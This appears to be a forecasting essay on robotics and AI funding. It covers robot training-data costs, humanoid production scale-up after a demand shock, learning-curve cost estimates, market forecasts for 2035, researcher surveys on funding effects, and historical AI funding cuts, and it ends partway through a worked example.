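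At $50 an hour, five minutes of data costs about $4, so teaching a robot a simple skill may soon cost almost nothing once a company has paid for the initial training. Reliability is the remaining problem, especially for chores with many steps. A robot that can't recover from mistakes and succeeds at each step 59% of the time has a 7% chance of finishing a five-step chore. At 83% per step the chance is 39%, and at 99% it is 95%. Generalist chose short, simple tasks and ran its own tests, so its GEN-1.5 results don't show that robots can clean an unfamiliar kitchen.

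### The data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robot developers can collect enough data this way. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have far less experience than that.

If those are years of nonstop reading, they come to 876 million hours. Generalist was adding about 10,000 hours of data a week in late 2025, and at that pace it would need almost 1,700 years. At $50 an hour, the data would cost $44 billion, less than F-Prime's projection for all robotics investment in 2026. Recording it would take 438,000 operators a full year. Raising that much money for one dataset is unlikely, but the cost looks less prohibitive than the 1,700 years.

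An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects may teach very different amounts, so comparing them doesn't give a firm target for how much data robots need. Generalist said in November 2025 that robotics was no longer limited by data. GEN-1.5 is some evidence that robots can become useful with far less than 100,000 years of experience, though so far only on simple tasks.

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can collect data while they work. Pertsch also expects the cost of data to fall rapidly once robots earn money while recording it. More than four million industrial robots were working in factories in 2023, but It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* argues that robots already in use produce very little useful data.

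Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since robots need data to become useful but must be useful to collect much of it. Outside funding matters most before robots reach that point. If investors left now, developers would have to pay for each recorded hour out of limited sales. Once robots could cover their own costs, data would keep growing even in a funding slump, at a rate that depended on how many robots factories could make.

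Humanoid makers have shipped more than 38,000 robots so far in 2026. If each recorded 1,000 useful hours a year, together they would record 38 million, 19 times as many as the 1,000 operators. But theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth in shipments, and robots there probably do little skilled work with their hands.

### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, and that humanoids trained mainly on video will not become dexterous. If he is right, developers could spend billions recording the wrong kind of data.

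Robots can do some delicate tasks without a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who designed a set of challenges for humanoids said that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations.

This partly answers Brooks, but Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these challenges. The robot with the key was about five times slower than a person. It also lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. Better touch might help most with reliability and transfer, which these robots still lack.

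Some researchers already record touch. Hao-Shu Fang of the University of Maryland led a project that collected more than 110,000 robot sequences with force and touch readings, on tasks such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. If robots need such data, repeating GEN-1's 500,000 hours with touch sensors would cost $25 million at $50 an hour, plus the sensors, which the industry could easily afford. More spending is less certain to produce a robot hand that feels as much as a human one and survives years of work.

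### Help from general AI models

Spending on general AI could also improve robots, though the connection is weak so far. Many robot models contain a small language and image model that interprets instructions and recognizes objects. Physical Intelligence used one with three billion parameters, and Figure used one with seven billion. These small models are already good enough for that job, so a better chatbot does not directly produce a better robot, according to *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

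In the essay, ameliakmichael suggests that this could change suddenly once general models become capable enough. The models might build simulations that reproduce friction accurately, work out from ordinary video which movements a robot should make, or invent training methods that need much less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that if AI systems in a data center discovered a way to learn from few examples, it would very likely work on real-world tasks too. Any of these advances would let robot developers skip much of the data collection that current forecasts assume.

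A general model could also direct a robot while a specialized model handles fast movements. Anthropic tested its models as supervisors in this setup and found that, overall, robots still performed worse with supervision than without it. The best recent supervisors preserved most of the specialized model's performance, whereas earlier ones lost most of it. On tasks that the specialized model could not do alone, the strongest supervisors improved the results.

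A good reason for doubt, which ameliakmichael acknowledges, is that AI coding agents have become very useful in neighboring fields without dramatically speeding up robotics. This may be because robots need data that only physical work can provide. Developers may also bring robots to human-level skill by scaling up their current methods before general models help much.

A forecast for robotics should state its assumptions about spending on both general AI and robotics. If robotics funding fell while AI developers kept growing, better simulations and learning methods could make up for some of the robot data that companies could no longer afford to collect. A general AI slump would remove that help and could also cut the robotics budgets of companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla.

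## How fast robot production could grow if capital were plentiful

If robots learned to cope with unfamiliar objects and places, demand for them could rise much faster than factories could meet it. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how quickly production would catch up. Their report for Epoch AI is a conditional forecast with four conditions:

- Robots become able to do most manual tasks that people can do.
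- This causes a demand shock, a sudden large rise in what buyers want, at the end of 2027.
- Capital becomes so plentiful that it no longer limits production.
- Ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, without superintelligent AI or large numbers of robots that build other robots.

The forecast covers all four together, so it gives no estimate of what more money would achieve if robots stayed as they are.

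### Production in 2025

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | About 33 million | 42 months |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt this trend will continue because going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, research and data collection still accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. Quadrupeds are a better guide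 to how fast production could grow, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies ship. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry group put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000, without disclosing how it counted them. The counts differ even for single companies. Counterpoint counted more than 7,000 humanoids shipped by Unitree, and IDC counted roughly 5,000.

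### What past demand shocks achieved

Denain and Rivière first looked at how much faster factories produced complex goods after earlier shocks. They compared production multipliers, the factors by which output grows each year. The last column shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the one before.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, World War II | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
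| US tanks, World War II | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, World War II | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, World War II | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small camera-piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

The cases judged most comparable give a range of 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes synthetic rubber at the top and drones at the bottom, although drones are the only robots in the table.

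They then assume that growth in humanoid production slows to a doubling every nine months, with production reaching 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. This is consistent with Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 for 2026, which is roughly the annual rate in the middle of that year. Two doublings over the following 18 months would raise the rate to about 200,000.

A doubling every nine months is an annual multiplier of 2.52. A shock would raise this to between 2.52 × 1.4 ≈ 3.5 and 2.52 × 2.2 ≈ 5.5. After three years, annual production would be between

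200,000 × 3.53³ ≈ 8.8 million

and

200,000 × 5.54³ ≈ 34 million.

Denain and Rivière give a range of 10 million to 30 million.

The upper end looks too high, because production would have to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than in any of the historical cases. US tanks are the closest match, since their production was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock. If humanoid production grew as fast as tank production did afterward, it would reach about 18 million.

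Wartime governments could order car factories to make weapons, a power robot companies don't have. On the other hand, a robot that could replace much of the world's manual labor might attract more money than any of these goods did. Denain and Rivière don't know whether the comparison is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Experts can also underestimate what factories will achieve under pressure. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets calculated that the United States lacked the capacity. US factories made twice that number in 1944 alone. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that extra demand raised productivity most in plants already near capacity. These plants were more likely to switch from building aircraft nearly by hand to using production lines, and they outsourced more work.

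### Factories and components

The other approach is to estimate what robot makers would need and how soon they could get it. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but companies can convert a car plant to robot production in 6 to 10 months.

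They estimate the required floor space from Agility's RoboFab, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. If RoboFab reaches 60% of that target, they calculate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. At that output per square foot, the same floor space would produce fewer than 800,000 a year.

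Companies have increased production at very different rates. Figure reports that it went from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Tesla, which has far more money, was still installing its first dedicated Optimus lines in July 2026, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

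Most components are plentiful. Even a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories now make. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor turn a heavy joint slowly and with more force. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six, so

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

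The estimated ceiling is the same for cycloidal reducers, since two million are made and each robot uses four, which is enough for 500,000 robots. Other parts would become scarce at higher volumes.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current supply could support |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
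| High-resolution encoders (joint position sensors) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

These ceilings are too high in one respect, because they leave out other industries' demand for the parts. They may be too low for some components, because public production data is scarce.

More investment can raise these production limits, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chip manufacturing. Under a demand shock, Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly grow 10-fold to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. Supplies of torque sensors and encoders would also have to grow 4-fold to 12-fold.

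Production of roller screws may be harder to expand. Du and Isayama (2024) explain in *Humanoid Robot* that each screw can take an hour or more to make on high-precision grinding machines. Chinese screw makers import about 95% of their equipment, and Japan and some European countries restrict exports of advanced machines to China.

Suppliers also have to believe that demand will last. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) found them hesitant to invest in capacity, although developers had attracted about $10 billion. A forecast that assumes plentiful capital therefore has to assume it for the companies that make gears and screws as well as those that assemble robots.

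More complex hands could lower the production ceiling again. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, the motorized units that move its joints, in each hand. If similar hands became common, each robot might need three times as many reducers. A reducer supply that could support 5 million to 15 million simple humanoids would then be enough for only about 1.7 million to 5 million. But warehouse work may not require such hands, and better software has already let robots do precise tasks with simple grippers.

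### The range for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière grade annual production rates for humanoids by how much would have to go right:

| Annual rate at the end of 2030 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and new factories open on schedule |
| Above 15 million | Would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers, and probably simple designs |

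The grades have no probabilities attached, so forecasters can't average them with other scenarios or score them later without adding their own.

The range is lower than the 10 million to 30 million estimated from past shocks, mainly because factories take time to build. The historical comparison assumes three full years of faster growth. In the estimate based on factories and components, robot makers spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years. Two years at the same wartime multipliers would give 2.5 million to 6.1 million, so the lost year explains most of the difference. Subtracting a whole year may be too much, though, because the wartime figures already include some of the time companies spent converting factories.

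The lowest grade hardly depends on the shock. If production kept doubling every nine months after 2027, it would reach 3.2 million robots a year by the end of 2030. Reducer makers' current expansion plans would support roughly 1.5 million to 3 million. Unless robots become much more capable, finding buyers for that many would be harder than making them.

The whole range could be too low if advanced AI speeds up production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI makes human workers more productive by directing them, followed by one in which robots run factories on their own. Denain and Rivière exclude both stages, but they expect that robots building other robots will speed up production after the first few waves.

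### Learning curves and the cost of a robot

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates how far mass production would lower costs. Todd starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000, when companies make perhaps 10,000 a year, and uses a learning curve, also known as Wright's law:

cost = a × X^b,

where X is the total number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first one and b is negative. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling, 2^b is 0.8 and b is about −0.32. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, which gives

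$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700.

Todd applies this to annual production instead of the total ever made, but the two rise by the same factor if growth is steady.

The 20% comes from solar energy, and Todd cites a range of 5% to 40% for other industries. Over ten doublings, the two ends of that range give results that differ about a hundredfold.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
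|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 10% | $34,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

Recent prices have fallen more slowly than 20% per doubling. In IDC's figures, the average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year while shipments rose 5.3-fold, or 2.4 doublings, which works out to a fall of about 8% per doubling. But prices include profits or losses, and the average also depends on which robots people buy. *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that full-sized models will grow from 30% of the Chinese market in 2026 to 70% in 2028, so the average price could rise even while each model gets cheaper.

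Learning curves are also unreliable for young technologies. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that a product's costs may not follow the curve, and may even rise, before it reaches the market.

The effect of production experience is also hard to separate from that of general technical progress, because both usually grow steadily. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, separated them using data from World War II, when military orders rose and then fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. Across more than 500 products, they attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time, though the effect of experience varied greatly between products.

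A demand shock can compress decades of production experience into a few years, but it can't do the same for progress elsewhere in the economy. If experience accounts for half of Todd's cost reduction on a logarithmic scale, a very rapid thousandfold expansion would lower the cost to

$100,000 × 0.8^5 ≈ $33,000.

The difference between a $10,700 robot and a $33,000 one is small when spread over its working hours. Todd assumes that a robot works nonstop for three years, so the hardware would cost about $0.40 an hour at the lower price and $1.25 at the higher. Maintenance would roughly double both figures, but either would still be small compared with a $30 hourly wage if the robot could do the job. Durability is a bigger concern than price, since Roland Berger found that advanced robot hands last less than a year in heavy use.

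Todd also estimates how many robots converted car factories could make. The world produces about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity by weight could go to 80-kilogram robots, the total would be

90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take under five years.

Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. A billion of the humanoids in Denain and Rivière's calculation would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production. One reader told Todd that suppliers are usually the bottleneck and guessed that the expansion would take 20 years. Todd gets a similar figure if car factories aren't converted, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years with output doubling every year.

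### Market forecasts for 2035

Analysts usually forecast sales without specifying a demand shock. The consulting firm Bain forecasts humanoid robot sales of $38 billion to more than $200 billion in 2035, but other published forecasts fall well outside that range.

Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) also gives the $38 billion figure, up from $6 billion in an earlier forecast. Du and Isayama assume sales of 1.4 million robots in 2035, which they think would cover 10–15% of jobs in car manufacturing and hazardous work.

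Barclays expects a $200 billion market by 2035 only "under the most optimistic scenarios", in which humanoids spread from warehouses to services and homes. Its low case is at least $40 billion, according to Quinn's *"Physical AI" Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035*. But a heading in Barclays' *Robots roll out, economies rewire* (Fiotakis, Keller and Todorova, 2026) presents the $200 billion as the forecast, without the condition.

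Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) gives the lowest forecast. Dividing each forecast's sales revenue by its number of robots gives the average price it implies.

| Forecast for 2035 | Sales | Robots sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | $15 billion | 700,000 | $21,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | $38 billion | 1.4 million | $27,000 |
| Roland Berger, baseline | $300 billion | 10 million | $30,000 |
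| Roland Berger, optimistic | $750 billion | 30 million | $25,000 |

The highest sales figure is 50 times the lowest, but the average prices are all between $21,000 and $30,000. The analysts' disagreement is almost entirely about how many robots customers will want, which depends mainly on how much useful work robots can do.

So far, forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (July 2024) predicted 38,000 for 2030, but Counterpoint expects companies to exceed that in 2026. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) forecast 510,000 for 2030, and IDC had raised this to 750,000 by the end of September.

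These errors don't show that the higher forecasts for 2035 are right. Goldman Sachs expected almost all humanoids sold in 2030 to do industrial work. Today's demand from entertainment and research could level off long before it reaches millions a year.

Even IDC's higher figure is far below the 5 million to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a demand shock. Their figures are annual rates at the end of 2030. Because production would be growing so fast, the total for the year would be about half as large, which is still three to seven times IDC's forecast.

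None of the 2035 forecasts specifies a path for investment. Interact Analysis comes closest to stating the conditions for its forecast, which include better AI, clearer regulation and robots that pay for themselves. It expects large-scale commercial demand to take off only in 2032. It expects China to account for over 65% of robots sold for practical work in 2035, because of government investment, subsidies and purchases by state-owned companies. A cut in Chinese public spending could therefore reduce sales even if private investors still had plenty of money.

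## What surveys and past funding booms and cuts show

Every model of a funding cut depends on assumptions about how funding affects research. AI researchers have estimated this effect, and several past funding cuts provide a rough check on their estimates.

### Researchers' estimates

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts collected responses from 738 researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences. A random subset of them estimated how much less AI capabilities would have advanced over the past decade if every lab had had half as much funding. The median answer was 35% less progress.

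The 2016 figures in this table come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), an earlier round with nearly the same wording.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
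| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall fivefold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |

Only 59 to 71 people answered each question in 2016, so differences of five or ten points between the two years could easily be due to chance. The 2022 losses add up to 220%, which is possible because the inputs depend on one another and funding pays for most of the other inputs.

The imagined changes also differ in size. Halving funding lowers its level, while halving algorithmic progress lowers a growth rate. A fivefold fall in hardware costs is about half as large as a 20-fold fall on a log scale, and a fixed budget then buys a quarter as much compute as it would after the 20-fold fall. If each halving of resources removes 35% of progress, two halvings leave 0.65², or 42%, which is a loss of 58%. That is very close to the 60% median for hardware, so the two answers are consistent,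 even though partly different people gave them.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the questions with a larger group in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The whole survey drew 2,778 responses, though each person again saw only some of the questions. The paper charts the results on inputs without giving exact medians. Participants thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. A year earlier, algorithmic progress had tied for the second-largest effect.

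Answers varied widely for every input. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues took as a sign that some had misunderstood the question. Taken literally, an answer of 100% for funding means labs with half the money would have achieved nothing in ten years. Some people may have entered the share of progress that would remain instead of the share lost.

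### Comparing 35% with simple arithmetic

A simple calculation, separate from these surveys, gives a much smaller loss. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, cite an estimate that training compute doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, a developer with half as much compute as another stays six months behind, which is 5% of a decade's growth on a log scale.

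This calculation treats every doubling of compute as an equal amount of progress, as the proportional model of time horizons does. Survey respondents may have measured progress differently. In 2016, AI Impacts told them that "progress in AI capabilities" was an imprecise concept and to answer as they naturally thought of it.

Another model shows how much the choice matters. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), as in Gan's model, compute grows fourfold a year and the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Halving compute cuts the pace to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it would have been. If nothing else affects the pace, research progress over a decade is 29% lower, close to the researchers' median.

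The 29% loss is still a delay of only about half a year. In this example the pace of research doubles every year, so most of the decade's progress comes near the end, and missing the last six months removes 29% of the total. The same percentage loss can mean very different delays, depending on how progress builds up.

| How progress grows over the decade | Delay equal to a 35% loss |
|---|---|
| By the same amount every year | 3.5 years |
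| Doubling every 2.5 to 3 years | About 1.5 years |
| Doubling every year | About 7 months |

The middle row matches Douglas and Verstyuk's index of machine learning benchmarks, which doubles about every 2.5 to 3 years. Many researchers see progress as accelerating. In 2023, 60% said their area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. Their 35% may therefore correspond to a delay of well under 3.5 years. A survey could avoid this problem by asking how many months later today's best systems would have arrived.

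Funding also pays for people, and staff numbers grow more slowly than compute. If a company's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, a company with half as many people is about 1.5 years behind. Douglas and Verstyuk give people most of the weight. In their model,

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where Y is research output, K is computing capital, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. Halving computing capital reduces output by 13%, halving the number of researchers reduces it by 43%, and halving both reduces it by 50%.

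In the 2022 survey medians, by contrast, researcher effort mattered least and hardware mattered most. Douglas and Verstyuk set the exponents from the share of income that US research organizations spend on pay. That share is a poor guide to today's leading AI developers, which spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute. The survey respondents, however, may have overestimated hardware's importance because they had watched larger models succeed for ten years.

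The survey answers may also be unreliable. The 2016 questions came with five sample answers that all included 20%, which could have pulled people toward low numbers. Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the 2023 survey. The combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task was 17 years away when people named the year, but 34 years away when others gave probabilities for fixed years.

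The same researchers also badly underestimated the speed of progress. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI produced the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations in less than three years. Judging the past is easier than predicting the future, but forecasters should still treat 35% as informed opinion rather than a measurement.

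### Britain after the Lighthill report

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess AI research. In his report, published in 1973, Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but he harshly criticized the work meant to connect them, especially the building of general-purpose robots. Programs that handled small, artificial problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively.

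Public support then shrank, and substantial AI research survived at only a few British universities. The sums were small by later standards, mostly grants to a handful of groups. The recovery involved far more money. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey Programme, a five-year computing effort that included AI and was worth about £350 million, including industry's contribution.

Disappointment came before the funding cut, so the cut did not cause the problems Lighthill described. But Lighthill was an outsider, and leading AI researchers disputed his verdict in a televised debate. The cut did then cause some delay. At the University of Edinburgh, a robot called Freddy had learned by 1973 to assemble a toy car from a pile of parts, but work on it soon stopped for lack of funds.

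Cheaper research continued. In 1977, David Warren and colleagues at Edinburgh completed a compiler that made the programming language Prolog fast enough for serious use. Geoffrey Hinton finished a doctorate there in 1978 and then found work in the United States. He later became one of the main developers of neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting connections between simple units. The field still benefited fully from his training, though Britain lost some of that benefit.

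The AI researchers who kept working through the funding cuts of the 1970s needed little more than a salary and time on a shared computer. Testing a new way to train a frontier model in 2026 would take far more compute, so a similar cut today could stop work that would have continued in the 1970s.

### The US collapse of the late 1980s

American companies spent heavily in the 1980s on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. One of the best-known systems configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. Many buyers ran these programs on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language of the time. Government funding also grew. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program,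 which aimed to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech.

The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed in 1987. By then, cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software. Expert systems also proved costly to update and failed on cases their rules did not cover. Jack Schwartz, who became director of DARPA's computing office the same year, cut AI funding sharply because the work had not met its goals. The Strategic Computing program continued, but more of its money went to fast parallel computers.

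Most of the evidence again suggests that poor results led to the cuts, but Lisp machines and expert systems failed for different reasons. Lisp machines lost to better hardware, which hurt their makers but helped anyone who wanted cheap computing. Expert systems had a deeper problem because each new situation required more rules, and more money would have paid for more rules without removing the need to keep adding them.

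Other approaches kept advancing. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers. Three years later, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten postal codes, and in the 1990s banks began using the group's networks to read checks. AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Labs, paid for this research, so the group did not depend on the companies that had sold expert systems. DARPA, which had funded AI for 30 years, said that a planning program the military used to organize transport for the Gulf War had repaid that spending.

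Douglas and Verstyuk report that the two "AI winters", which they date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, do not stand out in their model of research output. This evidence is limited because their data before 2000 come mostly at ten-year intervals, which could easily hide a dip of a few years. They also assume that AI receives a constant share of all US computing capital, so a cut to AI alone would not appear in the model's inputs.

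Their data suggest one reason AI could recover. Available computing power grew almost entirely because prices fell, and businesses and households kept buying computers whether or not AI was popular. A slump today might affect prices more. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022, and AI has since become its main business. If AI developers stopped buying, chip designers would lose the customers who now pay for much of their research.

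### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Engineers from the country's main electronics companies worked together at a new institute in Tokyo. The government spent ¥50 billion to ¥60 billion on the project, or very roughly $400 million.

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project kept its funding for the full ten years, so it is the clearest case of disappointing progress despite continued funding. Its engineers achieved their main goal. They built parallel machines for logic programming, the approach behind Prolog, with hundreds of processors that could make more than 100 million logical inferences a second. But ordinary computers had become much faster in the meantime, and few customers wanted special hardware for logic programs. In 1992 Japan's trade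 ministry offered the software free to anyone.

Suppose a forecaster in 1982 had predicted that Japan would have commercially successful reasoning computers by 1992 if the government funded the project in full. The government did provide the full funding, but the prediction would have been wrong. A forecast of only the machines' speed would have done well. Funding led to progress on speed, which the engineers controlled, but the usefulness of that target depended on choices they had made at the start.

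More money would probably not have changed the result, since the main mistake was the choice of approach. A funding cut halfway through might have helped if it had forced the engineers to reconsider it, although nobody can test this. The project did train a generation of Japanese computer scientists in parallel computing, and research on logic programming continued elsewhere on a smaller scale.

Japan's Fifth Generation project also had a large effect on spending abroad. Fear of falling behind Japan helped persuade Britain to fund Alvey and the United States to fund Strategic Computing. Both countries acted on a forecast that turned out to be wrong, and both had their own disappointments at about the same time as Japan. The three programs are therefore not independent tests of how funding affects progress.

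### Self-driving cars

By 2022, companies and investors had put roughly $100 billion into self-driving vehicles. Much of the early investment came with firm launch dates. In 2016, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought that year, planned to open a driverless taxi service in 2019. Both companies missed their dates while funding was still plentiful.

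| Company | Funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Argo AI | $1 billion pledged by Ford in 2017; $2.6 billion in cash and assets from Volkswagen, announced in 2019 | Closed in October 2022 |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion from GM after 2016 | GM ended funding for its taxi service in December 2024 |
| Waymo | $5.6 billion round in 2024; $16 billion round in 2026 | Still expanding |

Argo's slow progress preceded its loss of funding. Ford concluded that profitable driverless cars at large scale were still a long way off, and Argo could not attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to driver assistance, which keeps a person in charge. Funding was also getting scarcer across the economy in 2022 as interest rates rose, so Argo might have lasted longer if money had been easier to raise. The closure ended Argo's driverless program at once, but Ford hired hundreds of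 its engineers, and Argo's founders soon started a self-driving truck company.

The causes at Cruise are harder to separate. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and the company stopped driverless service nationwide. When GM withdrew fourteen months later, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. A safety failure had therefore already slowed Cruise, and a rival's success had made catching up look less worthwhile. GM kept some engineers to work on driver assistance but dismissed about half of Cruise's remaining staff.

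Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also cut more than 200 jobs in 2023 and set aside its work on trucks. But Alphabet kept funding the taxi service, which grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025 and around 400,000 in early 2026. By late 2026 Waymo was attracting more money than ever. Its funding round that year valued it at $126 billion and made up nearly a third of the robotics funding that F-Prime counted in the first nine months of the year.

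Ride counts measure the size of a service, and the cars' driving ability may have improved at a different rate. But there is little sign that the closures of Argo and Cruise slowed Waymo, and they may have helped it by releasing experienced engineers and removing competitors. A forecaster who looked only at total industry funding in 2022 and 2023 would have expected the leading company to succeed later than it did.

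The result also depended heavily on one owner. Waymo had been in development since 2009, long before it had meaningful revenue, and Alphabet could pay for it from its advertising business. If Alphabet had given up in 2023, as Ford had the year before, the technology would still have existed, but another company would have had to buy it or rebuild it. The cuts that did happen can't be used to estimate how long that would have taken.

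## Why a forecast given low funding is not the effect of low funding

When Ford stopped paying for Argo, people outside the company learned that Argo's technology was progressing slowly. That gave them reason to expect driverless cars later than they had before, even if the loss of money itself caused no delay. A fall in AI funding would likewise be evidence that AI was progressing slowly.

If investors leave because new models disappointed them, research was already going badly before funding fell, and full funding might not have rescued it. If they leave because interest rates rose, the methods may work as well as ever, and progress could recover once borrowing became cheaper. A forecast conditional on low funding averages over both cases, weighted by how likely each is when funding is low. The effect of low funding is instead how much progress would change if funding fell while the technology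 stayed just as promising.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance that AI technology will disappoint over the next few years, and wants to know how stagnant funding would change the chance of reaching some milestone.

| | Technology disappoints | Technology does not disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that funding stagnates | 0.8 | 0.2 |
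| Chance of the milestone if funding stagnates | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Chance of the milestone if it does not | 0.15 | 0.60 |

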